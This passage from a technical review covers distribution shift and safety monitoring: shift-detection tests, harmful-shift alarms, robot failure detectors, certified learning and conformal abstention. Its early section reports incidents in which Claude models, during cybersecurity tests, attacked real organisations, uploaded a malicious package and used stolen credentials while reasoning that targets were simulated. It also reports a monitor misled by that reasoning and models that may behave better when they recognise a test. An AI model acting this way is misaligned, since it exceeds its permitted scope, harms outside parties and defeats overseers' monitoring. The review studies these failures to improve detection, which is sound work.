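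The evidence is weaker for coding, where the same prefix raised refusals only from 2.6% to 11.1%. The prefix also cut success on ordinary web tasks from 22% to 10%. Hahm and colleagues then used a language model to search for a better opening sentence, which raised refusals by an average of 66 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks with little loss of performance. But they chose the sentence using a few tasks from the same benchmarks, so its effect on other kinds of task is still untested.

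### Simulated exercises on real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a secret on another machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised its explanation. It had first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. It now concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards the view that the targets were simulated, and that their behaviour was reckless.

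In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model generally described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real in its reasoning.

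Stronger evidence that the system was real changed the model's written reasoning more than its actions. Anthropic added such evidence and replayed the model's run from just before it committed to the upload. The share of replays in which the reasoning acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as often as before. It stopped taking the original route only when told explicitly that the machine was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to make the upload.

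Reminders also became less effective within a few turns. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

These failures were silent because nobody was monitoring for them. The transcripts recorded the models' contact with real systems, and the models did not try to hide it. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching old transcripts and did not find the fourth, from January, until August. Its pre-release tests had given no warning either, because none of them combined mixed signs about whether the systems were real with a task that had no permitted solution.

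Some monitoring would not have helped. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Classifiers that block hacking would have stopped all three of the incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth, but they also flagged many actions from before the models reached the internet, because they were responding to hacking in general. The tests ran without these classifiers because hacking was the purpose of the exercise.

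The incidents may reflect a failure of transfer, in which the models learned in simulated environments that drastic actions do no harm and carried this over to the real internet. That would be a concept shift, since the same command is harmless in a sealed exercise and harmful outside it. Anthropic offers some support for this explanation, noting that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards concluding that they are in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. A version trained with more environments that teach appropriate boundaries also showed less biased reasoning, averaging 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

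But this is an interpretation. Anthropic found no single root cause, and the "it's only a simulation" justifications became rarer over the course of Mythos 5's training. The explanation also fits another of the incidents poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced how often it acted against the target from 69% to 23%, while more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A strong tendency to finish the task, whatever the setting, could explain much of the behaviour in both incidents.

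Test results for the newer models are also hard to interpret, because the models may recognise that they are being tested. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they correctly identified the environment as simulated in their reasoning. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a related disagreement between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute over a separate incident in the institute's tests. They differ on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If the models recognised the test, the improvement might not carry over to real systems.

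## Detecting a shift and telling whether it is harmful

Comparing prompt lengths would have revealed the shift that made the averaging probe fail on Gemini. Statistical tests can automate such comparisons, even for images and other inputs that are hard to plot. Detecting a shift doesn't establish whether it is harmful, though, and the impossibility proofs above show that no method can determine this in general from unlabelled inputs alone.

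### Comparing two samples

Rabanser and colleagues tested a four-step pipeline. It first compresses each input to a few numbers, because two-sample tests work poorly on thousands of pixels. It then runs such a test on the compressed source and target inputs to get a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. If it runs several tests, it corrects for their number. Finally, a person looks at the inputs that most clearly belong to the target.

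Black-box shift detection uses the model already in use to compress the inputs. A classifier of handwritten digits, for example, reduces each image to ten probabilities, one per digit, and the pipeline tests each probability separately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the cut-off where the share of source images below it differs most from the share of target images below it. If 70% of source images but only 55% of target images get a probability below 0.2 of being a six, the gap at that cut-off is 15 percentage points. Ten tests at the 5% level would raise too many false alarms, so the pipeline applies the Bonferroni correction and reports a shift only if at least one test has a p-value below 0.5%.

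Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = (average similarity within source) + (average similarity within target) − 2 · (average similarity between source and target)

If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0. If the average between source and target falls to 0.4 and the other two stay at 0.6, the result is 0.4. The test then repeatedly shuffles which points count as source and which as target. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the original.

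The third option is the domain classifier, which was also used to estimate the divergence. It is trained on half of the data, and the test flags a shift if the classifier's accuracy on the other half differs significantly from 50%.

Rabanser and colleagues applied these methods to small images altered with noise, rotations, missing classes and other changes. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected at the 5% level, by number of target images.

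| Method and type of shift | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Domain classifier, all shifts | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| MMD with its best compression, all shifts | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Black-box detection, all shifts | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Black-box detection, small shifts | 0 | 14 | 40 | 54 |
| Black-box detection, medium shifts | 14 | 38 | 66 | 76 |
| Black-box detection, large shifts | 32 | 82 | 96 | 100 |
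| Black-box detection, 10% of images altered | 11 | 25 | 54 | 66 |
| Black-box detection, all images altered | 26 | 64 | 84 | 86 |

These results are several years old, and newer methods need far fewer inputs. Black-box detection was the best method overall, and it needs no new model. It is particularly weak for monitoring safety priors, however, because the inputs can change without changing the outputs. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that this is very unlikely unless someone arranges it. But a hazard that a safety prior misses is one that it scores as safe. If the delivery robot's prior gives a glass partition the same low risk as an open corridor, a test on its risk scores cannot detect the glass.

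### Why rare dangers escape

Suppose the new danger appears in 0.1% of inputs. The chance that n independent inputs include at least one example is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 inputs

A batch of 128 inputs, the size used in one of the newest tests, has only a 12% chance of containing an example. A robot's inputs are also not independent. Thousands of consecutive images may show the same corridor, so the robot would need many more than 2,995 images.

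Even 2,995 inputs are enough only if the detector can recognise the danger from a single example. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions, and a change in 0.1% of inputs can move the cumulative shares by at most 0.1 percentage points. A gap that small is significant at the 5% level only with about 3.7 million inputs from each building.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which scores each input separately, may suit cases where only a few inputs have changed. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs will raise about 30 false alarms in 2,995 inputs, compared with about three true ones. Detection may also come too late, because unless someone collects images of the glass beforehand, the robot may capture its first one while already driving towards it.

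### Changes that do no harm

Large samples create the opposite problem, because they make trivial differences statistically significant. Rabanser and colleagues' tests found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that is supposed to be split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which does not harm a digit classifier. Rabanser and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and evaluated it on photographs taken from the other. Their shift tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

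How serious a shift looks to a person is also an unreliable guide to whether it harms a model. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) compared several ways of corrupting digit images. Moving the digit within the image arguably looked the least serious to the human eye, but it was the only corruption that consistently harmed the network.

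Rabanser and colleagues check whether a shift is harmful by having a person label the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target. If the model is often wrong about these inputs, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, the person had to label only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. The check works well for new hazards that look unusual, such as glass partitions, because they would be among the first images the person saw. It does not help with the yellow floor strips, because they look the same in both buildings.

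### Tracking violations as labels arrive

With enough labels, a team can monitor the harm itself, but running a test on each day's data produces too many false alarms. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 79%. Dividing the 5% among all the days fixes this but makes real problems harder to detect.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a confidence bound that holds at all times simultaneously. Let U be an upper bound on the source risk, calculated once, and let Lₜ be a lower bound on the average target risk after t labelled observations. The test raises an alarm as soon as

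Lₜ > U + tolerance

If the average risk never rises by more than the tolerance, the monitor raises an alarm with probability at most δ, however long it runs. The guarantee covers every kind of shift, including concept shift. It assumes that the loss is bounded, which is always true of a yes-or-no violation, and that observations are independent. Consecutive steps of a robot are not independent, so it would be safer to count each whole delivery as one observation.

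Suppose violations occurred in 0.1% of deliveries in the first building, and the team tolerates a rise of 0.1 percentage points. The true rate in the second building is 0.5%, so the lower bound has to come within 0.3 points of it to raise the alarm. A bound that ignores the variance of the losses would need about 205,000 deliveries. One that accounts for the low variance of rare events needs about 5,000, during which about 25 violations occur. Both figures leave out the uncertainty about the first building and the extra margin for continuous monitoring. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found in simulations that bounds that adapt to the variance raise the alarm sooner.

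A long safe period can delay the alarm, because the test tracks the average since monitoring began. If the robot makes 100,000 deliveries at the old rate before the rate rises to 0.5%, the average takes another 33,000 deliveries, with about 167 violations, to pass 0.2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every observation and acting on the first alarm from any test. This weakens the guarantee, because the average time to a false alarm is then only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ observations, or 20 deliveries for a δ of 5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a related method whose average delay shrinks as the harm grows.

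Labels can be incomplete when a shield is in use, because nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have been harmful. The team can still track violations caused by the prior's misses, because these come from actions the shield permitted.

Prediction-powered inference needs fewer labels. A second model estimates the error on every input, and a small random sample of true labels is used to correct its bias. If the second model estimates a violation rate of 0.3% but is 0.1 percentage points too low on the labelled sample, the corrected estimate is 0.4%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies it to sequential monitoring with a controlled false-alarm rate. The correction is unreliable for rare violations because a small labelled sample will often miss them.

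The weighted conformal test martingale of Prinster and colleagues builds on sequential tests that react to any departure from the source distribution. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), it adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm for concept shifts or extreme covariate shifts.

### Predicting errors instead of observing them

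*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to settings with no target labels. A second model, trained on labelled source data, predicts where the first model makes large errors. The monitor tracks the share of target inputs that the second model flags and raises an alarm when that share is clearly above the source rate of large errors plus a tolerance.

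In place of labels, the method assumes that inputs the estimator flags wrongly make up no larger a share of the target data, averaged over time, than of the source data. If this holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm, including an alarm for a harmless shift, stays below a chosen level. The estimator does not have to be accurate. In tests on four tabular datasets, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of their flags were wrong.

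The assumption protects only against false alarms. If an estimator's training data contains no errors involving glass, the estimator has no basis for flagging glass, and the monitor will not raise an alarm as violations increase. Amoukou and colleagues tested an easier case. They removed certain groups from the first model's training data and brought them back later, but the error estimator's training data apparently still included those groups.

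### Tests based on disagreement

If several rules fit the source data equally well but disagree on the target inputs, the source data are not enough to determine the right answers for those inputs. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use this idea in a test called the Detectron, which trains new classifiers to agree with the original on source data and disagree with it on a batch of unlabelled target inputs.

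Agreement on source data takes priority over disagreement on target inputs. With 50 target inputs, each disagreement has 1/51 the weight of one agreement on a source input, so all 50 disagreements together count for less than a single agreement. The test trains up to five classifiers in turn, each on the target inputs where every earlier one agreed with the original. It records the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagreed with the original. Repeating the procedure on 100 batches of fresh source data shows how much disagreement is normal, and the test raises an alarm if the target batch's share is higher than in 95% of those batches.

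The Detectron can detect a shift from very few inputs. On tissue images from different hospitals, a version that measures the classifiers' uncertainty detected the shift 97% of the time from ten images, compared with 16% for black-box detection. On heart disease records from different countries, it detected the shift 45% of the time from ten patients and every time from 50, compared with 13% and 46% for black-box detection.

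The test assumes covariate shift and treats the new classifiers' ability to disagree with the prior as a sign of harm. It could detect glass that the prior scores as safe if the new classifiers can tell glass from open corridor, because they could then label the glass unsafe without making mistakes on the source data. But they could also label a harmless new carpet unsafe in the same way. The test measures how little the source data constrain predictions on the new inputs, which is useful to know but is not the same as harm. Its 5% false-alarm rate applies to one batch with no shift, not to repeated testing or to harmless shifts.

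Rosenfeld and Garg's trained rival uses disagreement to estimate how large the harm could be. Their assumption, that the true labels' disagreement with the classifier rises no more than the rival's, takes the place of target labels. With n_S source and n_T target inputs, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ and is

target error ≤ source error + rise in the rival's disagreement + √( (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) )

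With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, the last term is 2.7 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 7.5 million inputs of each kind. The method bounds the error and is not an alarm test, so it has no false-alarm guarantee. The error can be low even when the bound is high.

### Harmful-shift tests from 2025 and 2026

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a disagreement test that monitors a model without needing the original training data. Users set the false-alarm rate directly. The paper proves, under assumptions about the shift and the correct labels, that D3M detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms from harmless ones.

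*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to prior-fitted networks. These models train in advance on millions of synthetic tables, then take a new labelled table as input and make predictions about further rows without retraining. (The "prior" in the name is a distribution over synthetic tables, not a safety prior.) The paper's test, CALD, briefly trains the network's last layers to give correct answers on a small labelled set of source examples and, at the same time, to contradict the network's own predictions on the new batch.

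These two aims conflict when the batch resembles the source, which keeps the error on the labelled examples high. That error falls when the batch is very different, because the network can then pursue both aims. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the error is unusually low compared with K earlier runs on source batches. With no shift, the false-alarm probability is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or about 7% for α = 5% and K = 50. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the error is lower on average under a sufficiently extreme shift, but the condition their proof requires did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it. When they measured the conflict between the two aims directly, they found the predicted difference on nine of the ten.

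They compared CALD with 15 other methods on 14 real shifts, using batches of 128 inputs. Seven shifts reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, and they call these harmful. The table gives the average share of batches that triggered an alarm, calculated from their results for each dataset.

| Method | Alarms on the seven harmful shifts (%) | Alarms on the other seven (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
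| CALD, on the TabICL network | 95 | 43 |
| CALD, on the TabPFN network | 77 | 53 |
| Highest class probability | 95 | 55 |
| Black-box shift detection | 88 | 53 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94 | 83 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance (a measure of distance from the training data) | 65 | 39 |

CALD's better version has the best combination of the two rates among these methods, but it is only modestly better than monitoring the network's confidence. The comparison also favours CALD, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted. The false-alarm guarantee does not cover a learning rate chosen this way. It does cover a fixed learning rate, which they report performs similarly on average.

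CALD did best on a shift in census income data that raised the model's accuracy by 9.4 points, where it never raised an alarm and 12 of the 15 other methods always did. But it almost always raised an alarm on two other mild shifts, in bank marketing and hospital readmission data. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no monitor of this kind can perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Harm depends only on whether more inputs fall where the model makes mistakes, but the monitor reacts to changes everywhere.

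This definition of harm is too lenient for many safety priors. The bank marketing shift counts as benign although accuracy fell by 4.4 points, which is 44 times the delivery robot's error budget of 0.1%. Judged against that budget, CALD's alarms were correct. Accuracy also combines misses with false positives, so it can fall without more violations.

### The cost of needless alarms

The 7% limit for CALD applies when nothing has changed, while the 43% in the table applies when something has changed but accuracy has fallen little or not at all. Since real environments change constantly, the second figure matters more to an operator. If five out of every 100 shifts are harmful, a detector with CALD's better rates raises about 45 alarms, of which about five are for harmful shifts. Staff may soon ignore all alarms if nine out of ten are for harmless shifts.

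Podkopaev and Ramdas note that needless alarms cause delays and make models more expensive to run. Alarms can also harm the people a system is meant to serve. Ginsberg and colleagues imagine a medical model that their test approves for some hospitals but not for another, whose patients may then receive worse care.

The cost of an alarm depends on what it triggers. Stopping a robot for a week costs far more than having someone label the 100 most unusual images. It is sensible to use a sensitive, label-free test to decide when to collect labels, and then use the labels to decide whether to stop the robot. This works only if the robot can operate safely, perhaps more slowly, while someone labels the images.

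### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Monitoring confidence worked well in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, even though confidence can stay high when a model is wrong. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, for example, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then added noise to the embeddings to imitate an update to the language model. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, no better than guessing, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifiers were more than 80% confident in 72% of their mistakes.

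A toxicity classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between toxic and harmless. Noise can move an input far onto the wrong side of that boundary, so the classifier mislabels it with high confidence.

The noise was probably much stronger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They equate a noise level of 0.02 with a rotation of about one degree, but their formula applies the noise separately to each of about 900 coordinates, which would rotate an embedding by about 31 degrees. They also caution that real updates may change embeddings differently. The experiment shows that confidence can stay high when accuracy collapses, but it doesn't show that ordinary updates cause such a collapse.

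The failure would also have been easy to detect. Confidence in a yes-or-no answer lies between 0.5 and 1, so the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of at most 0.025. A fall of 0.12 is almost five times that. An operator who compared the average with the usual 0.85 would have noticed the fall within a few hundred comments, but would have missed it by checking only whether 0.73 was reasonably high. This may be why confidence worked well in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which compared each batch with source data.

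Estimating accuracy from confidence is riskier. Rosenfeld and Garg found that earlier methods of estimating accuracy without labels tended to overestimate it, and by more as the true accuracy fell.

### Failure detection for robot policies

A robot monitor has to raise the alarm before a failure happens. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It builds on an earlier method, SAFE, which uses a probe on the policy's internal activations to estimate at each moment the risk that the current run will fail. SAFE raises an alarm if the estimated risk exceeds a threshold that varies over the run. It sets the threshold from earlier successful runs by conformal prediction, which limits false alarms to a chosen rate α as long as new runs resemble the earlier ones.

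SAFECAST adds runs under altered conditions, both when training the probe and when setting the threshold. The researchers put distracting objects in the scene in some runs and reworded the instruction in others, for example from "pick up the cube" to "grab the cube". The policy repeated each task under the new conditions, and they recorded whether it succeeded. SAFECAST uses these runs in place of labels from the actual target, assuming that the altered conditions resemble what the robot will meet.

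The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Each score is an average over nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST are the robot policies.

| Test | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
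| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every test, but on the real robot with π0 it scored well below a rule that predicts failure every time, which would be useless in practice because the robot would never finish anything. The rule's score implies that about 58% of the runs failed. At α = 0.1, SAFECAST scored 0.30. Unless its alarms were less accurate than random ones, it caught only about a fifth of the failures, and SAFE caught about a tenth. Even at α = 0.9, SAFECAST scored only 0.67.

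Rajaprakash and colleagues also report the area under a curve that plots failures caught against false alarms. On the real robot with π0, this area rose from 0.26 to 0.38. The curve covers only the tested values of α, so these areas can't be compared with the usual chance level of 0.5, and a method can increase its area just by raising more alarms, both true and false.

Combining changes to the scene and the wording in the added runs gave the best F1 scores in simulation, but pooling a much wider range of changes generally did worse than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may still get worse under conditions unlike those in the added runs, and that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee under shift.

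SAFECAST also learns from whether the robot completed its task, not whether it did so safely, so it would count a delivery as a success even if the robot clipped the glass.

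## Methods that certify a prior or refuse to use it

When a shift detector raises an alarm, someone still has to decide whether to keep using the prior. Some methods automate that decision. The system acts only if it has a guarantee about its errors on the target distribution, and otherwise refuses to act.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole environment

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The impossibility theorems concern the same data, but there the learner has to output a rule. Here it may reject the target instead. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

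- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its rule has a target error of at most ε.
- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy soundness by always rejecting. This form of the soundness condition assumes that some rule in the class H gives the correct output for every input in both settings, so λ is 0.

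One way to meet both conditions is to find where the rules that fit the source data disagree. Suppose a prior takes two inputs, the robot's speed and its closeness to the nearest obstacle, each measured relative to its source average. Suppose also that when moves are plotted on these two axes, a straight line through the origin separates the safe ones from the unsafe ones, and source moves are equally common in every direction from the origin. About 180 labelled moves are typically enough to fix the line's angle to within 1° either way. The lines that remain possible disagree only inside two opposite wedges, each 2° wide, which together contain about 1.1% of source moves (4° out of 360°).

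Outside the wedges, every remaining line gives the same label, so the learned line must be correct there in both buildings. The learner measures what fraction of target moves fall inside the wedges. If 1% do, its target error is at most about 1%, however much the rest of the distribution has changed. If 30% do, up to 30% of its labels could be wrong, so it rejects. The learned line might still be correct on all of these moves, so a rejection doesn't show that the prior has failed.

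A stricter limit needs more source data. For the wedges to contain only 0.01% of source moves, the learner must estimate the angle to within 0.009°, which takes about 20,000 labelled moves. The test also fails when unsafe examples are so rare that the source data contain none, because the boundary could lie in any direction. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan show that, in this case, the region of disagreement can contain a constant share of all inputs when there are many features, and the learner would reject even an unchanged target.

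Their other main method is moment matching. A moment is the average of a product of features, such as speed squared or speed times closeness. The learner compares source and target moments up to degree 2k and rejects if any differ noticeably. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial p of degree k to the source labels, with −1 for safe and +1 for unsafe, and classifies by the sign of p.

This works for classes in which the correct rule f always lies between two polynomials of degree k, p_down and p_up, that are close together on average. For any distribution,

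average of (p − f)² ≤ 2 · average of (p − p_down)² + 2 · average of (p_up − p_down)²

Let s be the average of (p_up − p_down)² in the source. Since p is the best fit there, the average of (p − p_down)² is also at most s. Both averages involve only polynomials, so they depend only on moments and stay nearly the same in the target if the moments match. The polynomial p can have the wrong sign only where it differs from f by at least 1. Ignoring sampling error, the target error is therefore at most about 4s. The number of moments to match is large, about 4.6 million for 100 features and k = 2.

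Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan use moment matching when one label is very rare. They check that the target inputs are concentrated enough for that label to remain rare, then output a rule that always gives the common label. For a safety prior, this could mean certifying a rule that calls every move safe. If no more than 1% of moves are unsafe, that rule meets a 1% error limit but misses every unsafe move. A certificate for a safety prior should therefore limit missed unsafe moves separately from overall error.

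Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the input distribution is unchanged, which is never true between two real buildings. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) considers a tolerant version, in which the learner must also accept shifts up to a chosen size θ. The error limit includes 2θ + 2ε, plus a term that divides errors on the source by θ + ε. If θ and ε are both 1% and two source errors are 0.1% each, these terms total 14%.

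### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate does not rule out concept shift. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove this with two targets whose inputs have the same distribution as the source. One target keeps the source's labels, and the other reverses all of them. The learner must accept the first target, and because it sees no target labels, it will also accept the second and be wrong about almost everything there. λ is 1 in the second case, and they conclude that an error of order λ is unavoidable. For the same reason, the test would accept the yellow floor strips, and it would accept a polished floor if the robot's states and actions looked as they did before.

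The multiple of λ also matters. The general guarantee for moment matching is 32λ + ε, so a λ of 0.1% allows an error of 3.2% + ε. Later work usually aims for opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest source error of any rule in H. If nothing has shifted and the best rule has an error of 0.5%, then opt is 0.5% and λ is 1%. The bound is then 1.5% + ε, which is three times the best rule's error before ε is added.

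*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes opt from this limit. The learner looks for a rule h that disagrees with each f in H on target inputs at most ε more often than f is wrong on the source. In the example, the limit falls to 1% + ε. The learner can check this condition without target labels, but it still cannot estimate λ.

Certifying a rule can also take far more data than learning it. A rule is monotone if switching on a feature never turns an unsafe input into a safe one. Without distribution shift, learning monotone rules over d yes-or-no features takes time that grows roughly as 2^(√d). Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that certifying them takes at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples once d is large enough. If 1,000 features are enough for the theorem to apply, that is about a trillion examples. They prove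 the same lower bound for rules that mark a convex region.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to networks that output a number, such as a risk score. The method computes features from both source and target data and accepts only if the features vary together in nearly the same way in both. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and suitably well-behaved source inputs, the running time is polynomial in the number of features and in 1/ε. For deeper networks with more general units, it can grow exponentially with 1/ε. The certificate covers only the rule that the method fits, so an operator cannot use it to approve an already trained safety critic.

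The efficient methods also assume something about the source, such as that its inputs are Gaussian, which is unlikely to be true of camera images from an office building. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some such assumption is necessary. For an arbitrary source, certifying even linear rules is at least as hard as learning rules made of ORs of ANDs, a problem for which researchers have long sought an efficient algorithm without success.

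### Refusing individual inputs

If 4% of steps in the new building face glass, rejecting the whole building wastes the other 96%. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced PQ learning, which lets the learner refuse individual inputs instead. P is the source distribution and Q is the target distribution. The learner outputs a rule and a set of inputs on which to use it. With high probability, the share of source inputs it refuses plus the share of target inputs it accepts but mislabels must be at most ε.

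The definition does not limit refusals in the target, because the target may consist entirely of unfamiliar inputs. However, the share refused there is at most the share refused in the source plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the robot encounters glass on 4% of steps and nothing else changes, the share refused is at most 4 percentage points higher than in the first building.

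Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a rule h on the source data. It then searches for another rule that agrees with h on the source data but disagrees with it on many target inputs, and refuses every input where the two disagree. It repeats this search until the accepted inputs on which any such rule disagrees with h make up at most a fraction ε of all target inputs, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

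The guarantee holds because the correct rule is a possible rival. If h were wrong on more than ε of the accepted target inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs while agreeing on the source, so the search would continue. The Detectron uses similar rivals to flag a whole batch, whereas Rejectron uses them to decide which inputs to refuse.

Rejectron needs the unlabelled target inputs for this. Suppose h is wrong on a narrow set of inputs that rarely come up in the first building, and the robot's new job produces those inputs all day. Each input looks ordinary by itself, so a filter fixed in advance would accept them all. Rejectron can detect that many target inputs fall where h disagrees with a rival that fits the source equally well.

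The theorem requires a lot of data. For a class with VC dimension D, n labelled source inputs and n unlabelled target inputs, the refusal rate in the source is at most ε* and the target error at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8D · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

For D = 10, reducing ε* to 0.1% takes about 1.8 billion inputs of each kind. If label noise gives even the best rule an error of η in both settings, no learner can guarantee errors and refusals below the order of √η, which is about 3% for an η of 0.1%, ignoring constants. The guarantee also assumes that correct labels never change, so Rejectron could accept the yellow strips as readily as the whole-building tests do. Like the Detectron, it may react to a harmless new carpet.

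Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove that, with no assumptions about the source, refusing whole targets and refusing single inputs are computationally equivalent. A learner that rejects a target has found a difference between that target and the source. Their method amplifies this difference until it divides the inputs into regions where the learner accepts, regions containing almost only target inputs, and regions containing almost only source inputs. It then refuses only the inputs that occur almost exclusively in the target.

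### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold for an existing risk score, so it can work with any safety critic. For example, given 99 unsafe moves that the critic has not trained on, it can set the threshold at the fifth-lowest of their risk scores. If a new unsafe move comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance, on average, of falling below the threshold and being missed. This holds even for a poor critic, although the threshold may then be so low that it blocks most safe moves as well.

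Under shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place. Suppose 10% of unsafe moves in the second building involve glass, which the critic scores as open corridor. The robot misses all of these and 5% of the rest, or 14.5% in total. In general, if the distributions of unsafe moves in the two buildings differ by d in total variation, the miss rate can rise by at most d. If the limit is 0.1%, a d of 0.1% could double the miss rate.

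*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method to decide when a robot policy should abstain. At each decision, the robot generates several candidate movements by adding random noise of size σ to one proposal, and a scoring function selects the best. All the candidates may be dangerous, so a small network predicts whether the selected movement would apply too much force, and the robot abstains if the predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

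The threshold is as permissive as it can be while the share of calibration decisions that are both executed and unsafe stays at or below

ε − 1 / (n + 1)

With n = 75 calibration decisions and a limit of ε = 5%, the method allows two unsafe executions. The smallest limit it can certify is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration decisions, with no unsafe executions among them.

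Singh and colleagues' theorem limits the share of executed decisions that are unsafe, but this calibration procedure limits unsafe executions as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot abstains. If the robot acts on 78% of decisions, a 5% limit on all decisions allows up to 6.4% of executed ones to be unsafe.

Singh and colleagues repeated the procedure on many random splits of their simulated data. The table breaks down the earlier median violation rates (the share of executed decisions that were unsafe) and adds the percentage of splits that stayed within the 5% limit.

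| Test conditions | Median violation rate (%) | Splits within the limit (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same as in calibration | 2.7 | 86 |
| Higher temperature setting | 4.1 | 81 |
| New objects | 3.8 | 78 |
| Different set of tasks | 4.4 | 79 |
| Noise outside the calibrated range (σ = 0.25) | 8.7 | 34 |

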